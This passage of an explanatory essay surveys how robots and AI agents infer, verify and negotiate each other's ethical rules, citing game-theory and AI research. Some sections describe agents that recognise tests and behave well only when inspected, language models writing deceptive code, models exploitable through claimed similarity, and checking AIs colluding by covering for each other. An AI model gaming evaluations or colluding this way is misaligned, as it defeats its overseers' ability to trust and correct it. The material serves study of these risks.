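In one method, the observer played the responder and chose its answers to push the norm beyond the range already seen. This raised the share of unique answers to 86.7%, but took 8.2 extra rounds on average. In the other method, the observer asked what the proposer would demand if an earlier responder had given the opposite answer. It picked the past round where this change would produce a norm most unlike those it had already seen. This raised the share to 83.5% with only 1.8 extra questions.

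Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such questions hard to answer. The questions should be easier for a robot to answer if its owner lets others run its decision program on invented cases. But some ambiguity remained in the simulation, even though the proposers answered honestly and followed exactly the formula that the observer assumed.

The same approach works at the passage. If a robot with an urgent load also has the lower battery, "the more urgent errand goes first" and "the lower battery goes first" both predict that it will go, so watching it go doesn't help an observer tell which rule it follows. If the urgent robot has the fuller battery, the rules make opposite predictions. For a robot that obeys its rule 95% of the time, one such meeting moves the observer from even odds to 95% confidence in one of the rules.

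### What behaviour can't reveal

Sometimes an observer can't create a situation that separates the explanations, because the question is what the agent will do somewhere new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much past behaviour can show in that case. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what in the world.
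- In the setting where the observer watched it, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct.
- It always chooses the decision that it expects to have the best result, by a measure that the observer can also see.
- The observer has enough data to know how often each outcome followed each decision.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between an old and a new treatment. 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of them recover with the new treatment, and half recover with the old one. For the other patients, the recovery rate is one third with either treatment. The new treatment looks at least as good as the old one for everyone.

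Now suppose the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. We can't be sure the AI will choose the new treatment, because we don't know from the data what it believes would happen to the remaining 60% if a drug changed their blood pressure. The patients whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug may have recovered because they were fitter or more careful about their health.

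The observer can only calculate the extremes, in which none or all of that 60% recover. The AI may therefore expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients to recover with the new treatment, and from 20% to 80% with the old one. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that fit the data perfectly. In one, the new treatment cures 80% of patients and the old one 20%. In the other, the new treatment cures 40% and the old one 80%.

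The ranges are narrower when the new situation was already common in the data. If blood pressure had been healthy in 90% of patients, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would have been 90–100% for the new treatment and 45–55% for the old one. The observer could then be certain that the AI wouldn't choose the old treatment.

Bellot and colleagues' general result gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. When the condition fails, at least two models of the world fit everything the observer has seen but lead the agent to different choices. The observer can't tell which one the agent has by collecting more data from the same setting. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, they can't use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

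Behaviour reveals even less about whether an agent thinks it is being fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the agent believes the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that behaviour alone can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that they are close to fair. Behaviour does give some information about how much harm the agent believes it causes.

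Three kinds of extra information can narrow the predictions:

- Observations from several settings help, especially if someone has deliberately changed the relevant conditions in some of them and the agent understands the effects of its decisions there.
- Data on the new setting can help even before the agent acts in it, such as how many of the new patients have healthy blood pressure.
- Knowledge of causes helps too. If the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once measured factors are taken into account, the patients already treated are a much better guide to the new ones.

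Weaker assumptions make the worst case larger. In the medical example, the AI might expect the new treatment's recovery rate to be up to 40 percentage points below the old one's. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting could be slightly wrong, this worst case grows to 55 points. If its beliefs are right but it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that measure counts as healthy, the researchers can guarantee only that the difference is at most 64 points.

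A robot that has watched another hundreds of times on dry floors may still have difficulty predicting what it will do on a wet one. If the other robot decides by estimating the risk of a crash, its past conduct may not show how far it expects to slide. Watching it in other buildings would help, and so would information from its owner about how it estimates braking distance. Prediction is easier if the other robot follows a rule such as "the robot on the right goes", which doesn't depend on its beliefs about the floor.

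## Checking commitments and guarding against exploitation

A robot that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, but if it cooperates only with other cooperators, a selfish robot gains by posing as one. A cooperative robot therefore has to check whether the other agent is really cooperative, and a good record at low stakes may not be enough evidence.

Suppose two delivery robots from different firms can each carry a parcel for the other. Having a parcel carried is worth 2/3 of a point, and carrying one costs 1/3. If each robot starts with 1/3 of a point, the payoffs are:

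| | Second robot carries | Second robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First robot carries | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| First robot refuses | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which each robot gains 1/3 by refusing, whatever the other does.

### How well cooperators have to recognise each other

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions using payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the action with the highest payoff at the moment, so here it refuses to cooperate. A constrained maximizer cooperates only with agents it believes are also constrained maximizers. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

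Three numbers determine which disposition does better:

- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited.

A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 when it cooperates with another and loses 1/3 when it gets exploited, so on average it receives

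1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so it averages

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is greater when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the robots are constrained maximizers, they do better than straightforward maximizers only if p, the probability that they recognise each other, is more than three times q, the probability that they mistake a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator. If p is 90% and q is 20%, the ratio is 4.5, and constrained maximizers average 0.45 points against 0.40 for straightforward maximizers. If only a fifth of the robots are constrained maximizers, the ratio has to exceed 6, and with the same error rates they fall behind, averaging 0.34 points against 0.36. Even when nearly every robot is a constrained maximizer, the ratio has to exceed 2.

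This calculation leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximizer recognises the other but is not recognised in return. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With the payoffs used here, it changes very little. The robot that carries loses 1/3 and the other gains 2/3, so the pair still gains overall. If each recognises the other independently with probability s, they average 1/3 + s/3, and s replaces p in the condition.

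### Why keep the commitment when the moment comes?

The main objection to Gauthier is that his argument supports seeming to be a constrained maximizer, or at most becoming one, but not acting like one. Once one robot has picked up the other's parcel, the other still gains 1/3 by refusing to carry a parcel in return, so a rational agent would apparently refuse.

Gauthier replied that we should assess dispositions first, and then judge acts by whether they express a rational disposition. An agent that would refuse at the last moment is a straightforward maximizer, and translucency means that others will often have noticed. It can't get the benefits of the constrained disposition and also stay free to drop it. Many critics don't accept that an act is rational because it expresses a useful disposition. A disposition to carry out ruinous threats might be useful if it kept others from ever calling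 the bluff, but carrying one out could still be foolish. Chiotis (2012) objects in *Morals by Convention* that Gauthier doesn't explain how an agent acquires the disposition.

This is easy to answer for a robot, because its owner installs the disposition before the robot meets anyone, and the robot doesn't reconsider once it is holding the parcel. Morris and Ripstein, in *Which Games Should Constrained Maximizers Play?*, likewise treat the constrained maximizer as a newly designed kind of agent. If the condition on p and q holds, a purely self-interested owner should choose the constrained program.

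Another of Franssen's objections still applies, because owners respond to each other's choices. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, not for rational actors who all choose their strategies. With a ratio of 4.5, constrained robots do better only when they make up more than 29% of the population. Below that share, each owner does better by switching to a selfish program, and cooperation disappears. An owner can also replace a robot's program after other owners have come to trust it, so the others need a way to check which program the robot is running.

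### Programs that test each other's principles

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned this debate into computer programs that could inspect each other's principles before acting. Four of the principles were:

- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- An unconditional defector never does.
- A conditional cooperator cooperates with any program that would cooperate with it.
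- A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other program's cooperation depends on it.

A reciprocal cooperator in effect checks how the other program will respond to cooperation and to defection. Because an unconditional cooperator will cooperate either way, the reciprocal cooperator exploits it. The table applies the four principles to the parcel example and gives the payoff to the program on the left.

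| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does best, and its whole advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from exploiting the most trusting program.

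The reciprocal cooperator is a reliable trading partner, but it is hard to call it ethical, because it exploits unconditional cooperators. The owner of an unconditional cooperator loses 1/3 of a point and has done nothing to deserve it. A program that gave this owner's interests proper weight wouldn't take advantage of the robot just because it could. In its defense, the reciprocal cooperator restrains itself with any partner whose cooperation depends on its own. Its principle also passes a simple universalization test, since all agents would cooperate if they all adopted it. And unconditional cooperators do some harm themselves, since they supply everything that the defector earns above 1/3.

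Another way to stop unconditional cooperators from subsidizing defectors is to protect them. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine strategies written in plain English. In each round, a language model reads two strategies and decides whether the first shares a sum equally with the second or keeps it all. One strategy, the "cooperation coalition", keeps the whole sum when paired with unconditional cooperators because they subsidize defectors. Another, "chivalry", protects unconditional cooperators by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat one.

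"Mirror" finished first, ahead of both of these. It shares with any agent that would share with it, including the unconditional cooperator. It narrowly beat the coalition, which gained from taking but lost a share when chivalry retaliated. In Glass's game, exploiting unconditional cooperators is worthwhile only if they outnumber protectors by more than about five to one.

Glass then simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. The unconditional cooperators almost died out in about 80% of the runs. In about 20%, they survived because agents playing chivalry protected them. These shares depend on which nine strategies Glass included, but the simulations show that a group can stay stable without exploiting its most trusting members if it starts with enough protectors.

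### Cooperating with a matching program

Danielson's programs need a reliable way to work out what another program would do, and this can become circular when each one's answer depends on the other's. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided the circle in 2004 with a program that only compares text:

1. Read the other program's code.
2. If it is identical to this program's code, cooperate.
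3. Otherwise, defect.

If both owners submit this program, each robot gets 2/3. An owner who submits anything else is refused and gets at most 1/3. Neither owner can gain by switching alone, so this is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The robots cooperate in a single meeting, with no reputation at stake and no judge.

The method is brittle. If one firm adds a comment or renames a variable, the texts no longer match, and two programs that would behave identically refuse to cooperate. The firms have to agree on every character beforehand, and a third firm's robot gets no cooperation if its program is written differently, even if that program is also cooperative.

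One fix is to simulate the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates without running a simulation in a small share of cases, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that share is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. A program that always defects then exploits Oesterheld's program in 5% of meetings and averages 0.37 points, well below the 0.67 it could earn by cooperating.

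The other repair uses mathematical proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The searching program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

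The outcome is less obvious when the program meets a copy of itself, since each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the copies cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. In rough outline, if there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate would be true. The proof system can establish this conditional. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

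A program's default action matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues show that if a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, the more suspicious program exploits it, however long the two are allowed to search. The outcomes of some other pairings remain unsettled, because a program may cooperate only because its search for a reason to defect failed, and proving that a search failed can take longer than the search itself.

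In practice, programs written by strangers are hard to analyse. Glass describes a 2013 tournament, open to any program, in which entries could read their opponents' code. The top three ignored it and played at random.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models may be much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, which is the test that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator fails. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code.

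If robots could recognise both cooperators and defectors with 88% accuracy, the ratio in Gauthier's condition would be 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. Constrained maximizers would then do better even if they made up only 16% of the population. But people wrote those strategies for ordinary tournaments, not to deceive a reader, so accuracy could be lower against an owner trying to pose as a cooperator. Models were also less accurate with programs that made random choices.

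Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception in a second experiment. Agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Between rounds, they saw the results and their opponent's previous code, then rewrote their programs. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Those told to deceive wrote misleading code more often but didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

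The researchers then calculated which type of agent would spread if agents imitated the more successful ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a game where agents move around a grid collecting coins, the plain payoff maximizers took over. Being able to read each other's code therefore doesn't guarantee that cooperators survive.

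### Agents whose rule nobody can read

All of this assumes that the code contains the rule. In a neural network, the code mostly describes how to multiply and add a very large set of numbers, called weights. Behaviour depends on all the weights together, so no line contains a rule such as "carry the parcel if the other robot will". Two networks can follow the same rule with completely different weights, and a small change to the weights can alter what a network does in some rare situation without a reader noticing. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and large networks, and hope that research on networks' internal workings will narrow it.

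Tennenholtz's comparison still works on weights, so two robots could check that they run the same model. That isn't enough if the model takes instructions, because one owner may have told its robot to be fair and the other may have told its robot to win. The parcel robots might do better to use networks for perception and leave the decision to a short program that both firms publish. Everyone can then read the rule, although the network can still distort what the program receives.

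Programs can also cooperate with only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight types of program that received an imprecise signal of which program they faced. Each cooperated if the signal made it likely enough, such as 80%, that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. With an 80% threshold, no population cooperated when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and every population did at 48%. This sharp change depends on an assumption about two of the unsettled pairings. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues see the results partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could cooperate by covering for each other.

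Language models respond to much weaker signals than these. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. With no information about the other player, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similar the other player was to it. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

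Cooperating with a similar agent can make sense because it will probably reach the same decision. But Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores the researchers described as random noise. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's reasoning, they regularly rated that model as highly similar. A selfish agent could probably exploit this by claiming to be similar or by imitating the other model's style of reasoning.

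### Certificates, tests, records and penalties

When robots can't read each other's rules, their owners have to rely on outside evidence or on incentives. The four main methods fail in different ways.

| Method | What it offers the other robots | How a selfish owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | An inspector approved one version of the robot | Change the software afterwards |
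| Behavioural tests | The robot kept the rule in the situations tested | Build a robot that recognises tests |
| Record of conduct | The robot kept the rule at past stakes | Wait for higher stakes, or register under a new name |
| Penalties | A breach costs the owner something | Avoid detection, or pay |

Loke compares certification to a driving test. An inspector or a simulation would check whether a delivery robot gives way to a cleaning robot, warns others of hazards and helps a broken-down robot. Robots could also download a city's cooperation rules from a shared platform. Loke accepts that no test can cover every situation, and that others may still take advantage of a robot built to cooperate.

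A certificate is more useful if other robots can check that it matches the software now running. The check works like Tennenholtz's comparison, but it uses a list of approved programs instead of a single text, so firms can use different programs and still cooperate. The check needs hardware that reports the software accurately even when the owner doesn't want it to.

A robot that can recognise tests can keep the rule in every test and break it elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if agents can change what they do without changing what others observe about them, as this robot can, the possible stable outcomes are the same as if nobody had inspected anything. Suppose a robot exploits others in 10% of real meetings but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in them. It will break the rule in only 0.5% of tests, so an inspector needs about 600 tests to have a 95% chance of catching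 it, instead of about 30 if it could not recognise tests. Tests should therefore look as much like ordinary work as possible.

A record is harder to fake because it comes from real meetings. Suppose a parcel robot that refuses to help once never gets help again, and its owner values each meeting 90% as much as the one before. By refusing, the robot gains 1/3 of a point now but loses future cooperation worth 3 points, so it keeps the rule. If the parcels in one meeting are ten times as valuable, refusing gains 3.3 points, which is more than the robot loses, so a selfish robot will break the rule even if its record is spotless.

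Penalties can fill this gap if they rise with the stakes. As with false claims at the charger, an auditor who catches one refusal in ten has to fine the owner more than ten times the gain, or about 33 points for the valuable parcels. A deposit paid beforehand would make the fine harder to escape. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) distinguishes this kind of cooperation, where a credible threat removes the risk, from trust. An agent that trusts another accepts the risk because it expects the other not to exploit it. He notes that legal scholars attribute most trustworthy behaviour to voluntary compliance with social norms rather than to legal penalties. Relying on fines alone would also be expensive, because they would have to be enforced for every small favour between robots.

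For ordinary parcels, a record of past conduct and a certificate that matches the running software would probably be enough. For rare, high-stakes meetings, the owners should add a deposit.

### How one changed line can reverse a robot's ethics

All these checks also have to guard against small changes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed that a small change can turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. The first robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button was which, and the second was an assistant that did.

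About once a second, the assistant ran through three steps:

1. It listed five possible actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, assuming that the "person" would follow its advice.
3. It scored each outcome and took the action with the highest score, if the scores differed enough to matter.

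The scores depended on how far each robot ended up from the wrong button. Ending on that button scored about 0.08, and ending a metre away scored almost 1. The formulas appear in an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016). If h is the score for the "person" and e is the score for the assistant, the three versions of the robot maximized the following:

| Version | Quantity maximized | What the assistant did |
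|---|---|---|
| Ethical | h | Pointed out the right button when the "person" headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | e | Went to the right button itself, sometimes blocking the "person" |
| Aggressive | −h | Pointed to the wrong button when the "person" headed for the right one |

The researchers changed a single line of code between versions. The ethical robot had been helpful because it predicted that the "person" would trust its advice. The aggressive robot used the same prediction to do harm, and gained nothing for itself. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator likewise uses the same inspection to recognise partners and to find victims.

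Vanderelst and Winfield call their result hardly surprising, and it is more a demonstration than a discovery. The scenario was simple, and the "person" was programmed to believe the assistant. A trained network's goal might not be in a single line of code, but further training can have a similar effect to editing one, as it did when Gemma models went from selfish to moral in 500 episodes.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield supported ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. By the 2018 version, they had serious doubts about putting any ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, users who adjust the settings, and above all hackers who could change the rules of an entire fleet. They suggested encrypting the rules or having each robot verify them with a secure server, but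 expected determined attackers to steal the keys.

Their argument that explicit rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable seems too strong. An attacker can easily target a few lines of rules, but an inspector can also easily compare them with the approved version. A harmful change spread across a network's weights would be much harder to find. They suggest that if a check fails, the robot should carry on without its explicit ethics. This is sensible if a simple, safe fallback takes over. At the passage, the fallback could be to let the robot on the right go first, with an emergency stop in case the other robot is already inside.

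## Judging and bargaining with agents that hold other rules

A robot that checks another robot's software may find that the other faithfully follows a different rule. A robot that seeks the greatest total then has to decide how to judge one that follows maximin, whether to work with it, and how the two can share a charger.

### How one agent judges another

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a procedure that an agent can use both to choose its own acts and to judge those of others. It has four steps:

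1. The agent assesses the situation, which gives it a set of beliefs and a set of desires.
2. It works out which acts are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It marks acts as moral or immoral, using its values and moral rules.
4. It applies a ranked list of ethical principles, which determine how possibility, desire and morality combine, and picks the act that satisfies the highest-ranked principle.

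The third and fourth steps are separate because people often accept an act that breaks a moral rule. A starving orphan who takes an apple has stolen, which is bad, but many would say the orphan did nothing wrong.

The paper's example is a small program with an agent called Robin Hood. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and his moral rule is that giving to the poor is good. He believes Paul is the only poor person. His first principle favours acts that are possible, desired and moral, but no act is all three. His second favours possible, moral acts that he doesn't want to avoid, and his third favours possible, desired acts that aren't immoral.

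| Act | Desired | Moral | Highest principle satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | No | Yes | Second |
| Steal from Prince John | Yes | No rule applies | Third |
| Court Marian | Yes | No rule applies | Third |
| Give to Peter | No | No rule applies | Fifth |
| Wait | No | No rule applies | Fifth |

Robin Hood therefore gives to Paul. He then learns that Little John has given money to Peter, and he can judge this gift in three ways.

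In a blind judgement, Robin Hood knows only what Little John did, so he uses his own beliefs, rules and principles. He would not have given to Peter, so he judges the gift unethical. In a partially informed judgement, he replaces some of his own information with Little John's. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Given those beliefs, Robin Hood's own principles recommend giving to Peter, so he now judges the gift ethical. In a fully informed judgement, he takes over all of Little John's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, and checks whether Little John acted as they require.

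The blind judgement is very strict because the program labels an act unethical unless it ranks first or ties for first in the judge's own ranking. Robin Hood would therefore also have condemned Little John for waiting. A robot that judged others like this would disapprove of nearly everyone. Condemning only acts that the judge's rules mark as immoral would be more sensible, and the model stores enough information to do that.

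### Disagreements about facts and about rules

Partially informed judgement can show whether two agents disagree about facts or about rules. Suppose A follows the greatest-total rule and sees B take 30 minutes at the charger. On A's figures, a minute is worth only 1 point to B, so B should have had none. But if B had an urgent order that day and believed a minute was worth 4 points, A's rule would give B the full 30 minutes. The robots then disagree about a fact, and B's owner can settle the matter by producing the order. If B instead accepts A's figures and took the 30 minutes because it follows maximin, using B's beliefs doesn't change A's judgement. Evidence about errands won't help in that case, and the owners need some way to choose between the rules.

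The method requires A to know what B believes. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents get this information. An agent that can excuse its actions by reporting its beliefs has a reason to claim beliefs it doesn't hold, and a claim such as "I thought Peter was poor" is hard to disprove.

A fully informed judgement tests only whether an agent follows its own principles, so a robot whose only principle is "I always go first" passes whenever it goes first. Cointe and colleagues accept that every judgement depends on the beliefs and principles used to make it. They also acknowledge that although their model can grade how moral an act is, its final verdict is only that the act is right or not. The model can't yet measure how far apart two agents' ethics are.

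### From judgements to trust

A single judgement is a poor basis for deciding whether to cooperate. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, extended the model so that an agent combines its judgements of another into an "image", which is the weighted share of the other's acts that conformed to the judge's ethics:

image = (total weight of conforming acts) / (total weight of all acts observed).

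The weights can reflect how recent an act was or how much it mattered. Suppose A has watched B on five visits to the charger. B broke A's rule on the first visit, when the robots disputed 30 minutes, and kept it on the next four, when they disputed 5, 5, 10 and 10 minutes.

| Weighting | Calculation | Image of B |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit counts equally | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| By minutes in dispute | 30/60 | 0.50 |
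| By recency (1 for the oldest visit, up to 5 for the newest) | 14/15 | 0.93 |

Boissier and colleagues' program labels an image below 0.4 "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 "neutral" and anything higher "congruent". If A requires a congruent image before it cooperates, it will work with B under the first and third weightings but not the second. The second weighting seems the safest for robots with different owners, because good conduct when little is at stake is weak evidence about an agent.

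The settings reflect moral attitudes. Weighting recent acts heavily amounts to forgiveness, and keeping the threshold low until the agent has seen enough acts amounts to tolerance. An agent can also keep separate images for separate sets of rules, so it might trust B to be honest but not to care for the environment. Moral rules can then depend on trust. One of the paper's examples is that it is immoral not to behave honestly towards an agent one trusts to be honest.

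Boissier and colleagues demonstrated the model on a simulated market where agents trade shares and currencies. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes an earlier version. Some agents hold environmental values, which sometimes conflict. Buying shares in a nuclear power company goes against promoting renewable energy but fits with fighting climate change, so the agent needs its ranked principles to decide. Other agents place random orders to create the noise of a real market. After each trade, the agents update their images of those involved.

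The later demonstration had three groups of ethical agents with different values, and a graph tracked the image that one agent, the judge, had of each of the others. Agents that shared the judge's ethics kept similar images, while most of the rest drifted slowly towards a level that depended on their conduct. Some of the random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because they handled only assets that the judge considered bad or only assets that it considered good. A trader with no ethics could therefore get a perfect image just because of the assets it was assigned.

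This is a proof of concept, and *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper on the same model, also calls it one. The demonstration shows that the program runs and that its images change as expected. It provides no evidence that agents using these images choose better partners, or that the images withstand deliberate manipulation by an agent.

The image also does not separate approval from reliability. Suppose B follows equal shares and takes exactly 20 minutes every day, while A's rule would give B none. A's image of B is 0, although A can predict B perfectly. The model lets A compute a second image using B's own rule, and that image would be 1. A should probably use the second image to decide whether to rely on B's promises, and the first to decide whether it wants to help B achieve its aims.

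### Negotiating a shared code

Agents with different rules could instead agree on a new one. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) proposes that software agents work out their ethics by bargaining, much as human groups may have developed norms of sharing food. The agents play a series of different games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They can recognise each other from game to game and simulate the consequences of their acts. Any agent can propose a rule for a certain kind of situation, and the others accept or reject it. Agents that do well survive, and the code of conduct that most of them hold at the end counts as the ethics of that society.

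Playing several games gives the agents more to trade. B could accept less time at the charger if A always gave way at the passage, although neither concession would be worth making alone. Playing several games also tests whether a rule is useful outside the situation that produced it.

Nallur and Collier report no results, because the system was still in development. They assume that an agent never departs from a code it has accepted, so they don't address how to check compliance. They also expect each agent's negotiating strength to affect the outcome, so the code may only reflect which agents were stronger. They admit that a society of agents might settle on a stable code that people would find unpalatable, and they suggest ruling out certain codes in advance. Someone then has to design those limits, which bargaining was supposed to avoid.

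### Settling conflicts by argument

Bargaining treats each party's rule as a demand. Another approach is to examine the reasons behind the rules, in the hope that some of those reasons are mistaken. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) presents the design of an adviser for a machine accountable to several stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance, and the adviser turns them into arguments that can attack one another. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attack each other and together they counter every attack from outside.

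Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, where this is illegal. The home has five arguments to consider:

- The parents' norms imply that it should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- The law implies that it should call the police.
- The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy, so they also imply not calling the police.
- The teenager argues that smoking for medical reasons wouldn't count as illegal.
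- The home's observations indicate that the smoking is recreational.

The last argument defeats the teenager's mistaken one. That leaves two acceptable sets of arguments, one in which the home calls the police and one in which it doesn't. The adviser chooses between them by comparing the values each set promotes. Its ranking puts legality at the top, so the home calls the police. If responsibility had been at the top, the home would not have called them. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume someone has provided.

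The published version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), adds steps before that last resort. The adviser first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments resolve the dilemma. If not, it combines their norms, since together they may support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in that context.

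The second step could help at the passage. Suppose a hospital's norms classify a blood delivery as an emergency but don't mention corridors, while a courier firm's norms require its robots to give way to emergencies but don't define them. Combined, the norms imply that the robot with the blood goes first, and neither organization has to give anything up.

Liao and colleagues reject majority voting, and they value arguments partly because the adviser can explain its recommendation by listing which objections it rejected and why. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also describes this as an advantage. But the stakeholders have to foresee the ethically sensitive situations, and the method can end in a tie. It would tie at the charger because, once A and B agree on all the facts, "the hour should earn as much as possible" and "the worst-off should do as well as possible"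 attack each other, and neither is a mistake. The robots can split the hour, though, so they don't have to choose between the two arguments.

### What the parties would agree to

Contractualism is the view that the right arrangement is the one the parties would agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI systems that must deal with people and other AI agents whose values differ. Their ideal agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains.

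Working out an ideal agreement is usually too expensive, so they propose that an agent choose among cheaper methods. It can follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulate a negotiation between the parties, which they call virtual bargaining. For important new cases it can bring the real parties together. The agent picks the method m that maximizes the expected value of

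(product of everyone's gains under m) − (cost of using m).

This formula has a technical problem because its result depends on the units used for points. Multiplying B's points by four doesn't change the best division, but it quadruples the product and leaves the cost the same, so an agent might start a full negotiation that it would otherwise have skipped.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 short cases about AI agents. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule was best in the easy cases, but in the hard ones breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. When prompted to follow rules, the models used little computation but did poorly on the hard cases. Prompting them to simulate a bargain gave almost perfect results on both kinds, though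 it used the most computation. When the models could choose their method, they mostly saved the simulation for the hard cases.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what an ideal bargain would produce, so the near-perfect score mainly shows that models can reason this way when asked to. The researchers describe the experiment as an initial illustration.

Virtual bargaining is also riskier between machines than in a written case. The robot that brought blood to the passage could have simulated a negotiation, concluded correctly that the other firm would agree to let it through, and still crashed, because the other robot hadn't taken part. An owner could also build a robot whose simulated negotiations tend to come out in its favour. A simulated agreement can help a robot make a good proposal, but the robot shouldn't act on it until the other robot has accepted.

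### A compromise at the charger

Suppose A holds the greatest-total rule, B holds maximin, and C has no rule. The simplest compromise is to give the two rules equal weight and average the divisions they recommend. A then gets 31 minutes, B 15 and C 14. The table compares this compromise with some alternatives.

| Division | Minutes for A, B, C | Points for A, B, C | Total | Worst-off robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
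| A's rule | 50, 0, 10 | 150, 0, 20 | 170 | 0 |
| B's rule | 12, 30, 18 | 36, 30, 36 | 102 | 30 |
| Average of the two | 31, 15, 14 | 93, 15, 28 | 136 | 15 |
| A deal between A and B | 34.5, 17, 8.5 | 103.5, 17, 17 | 137.5 | 17 |
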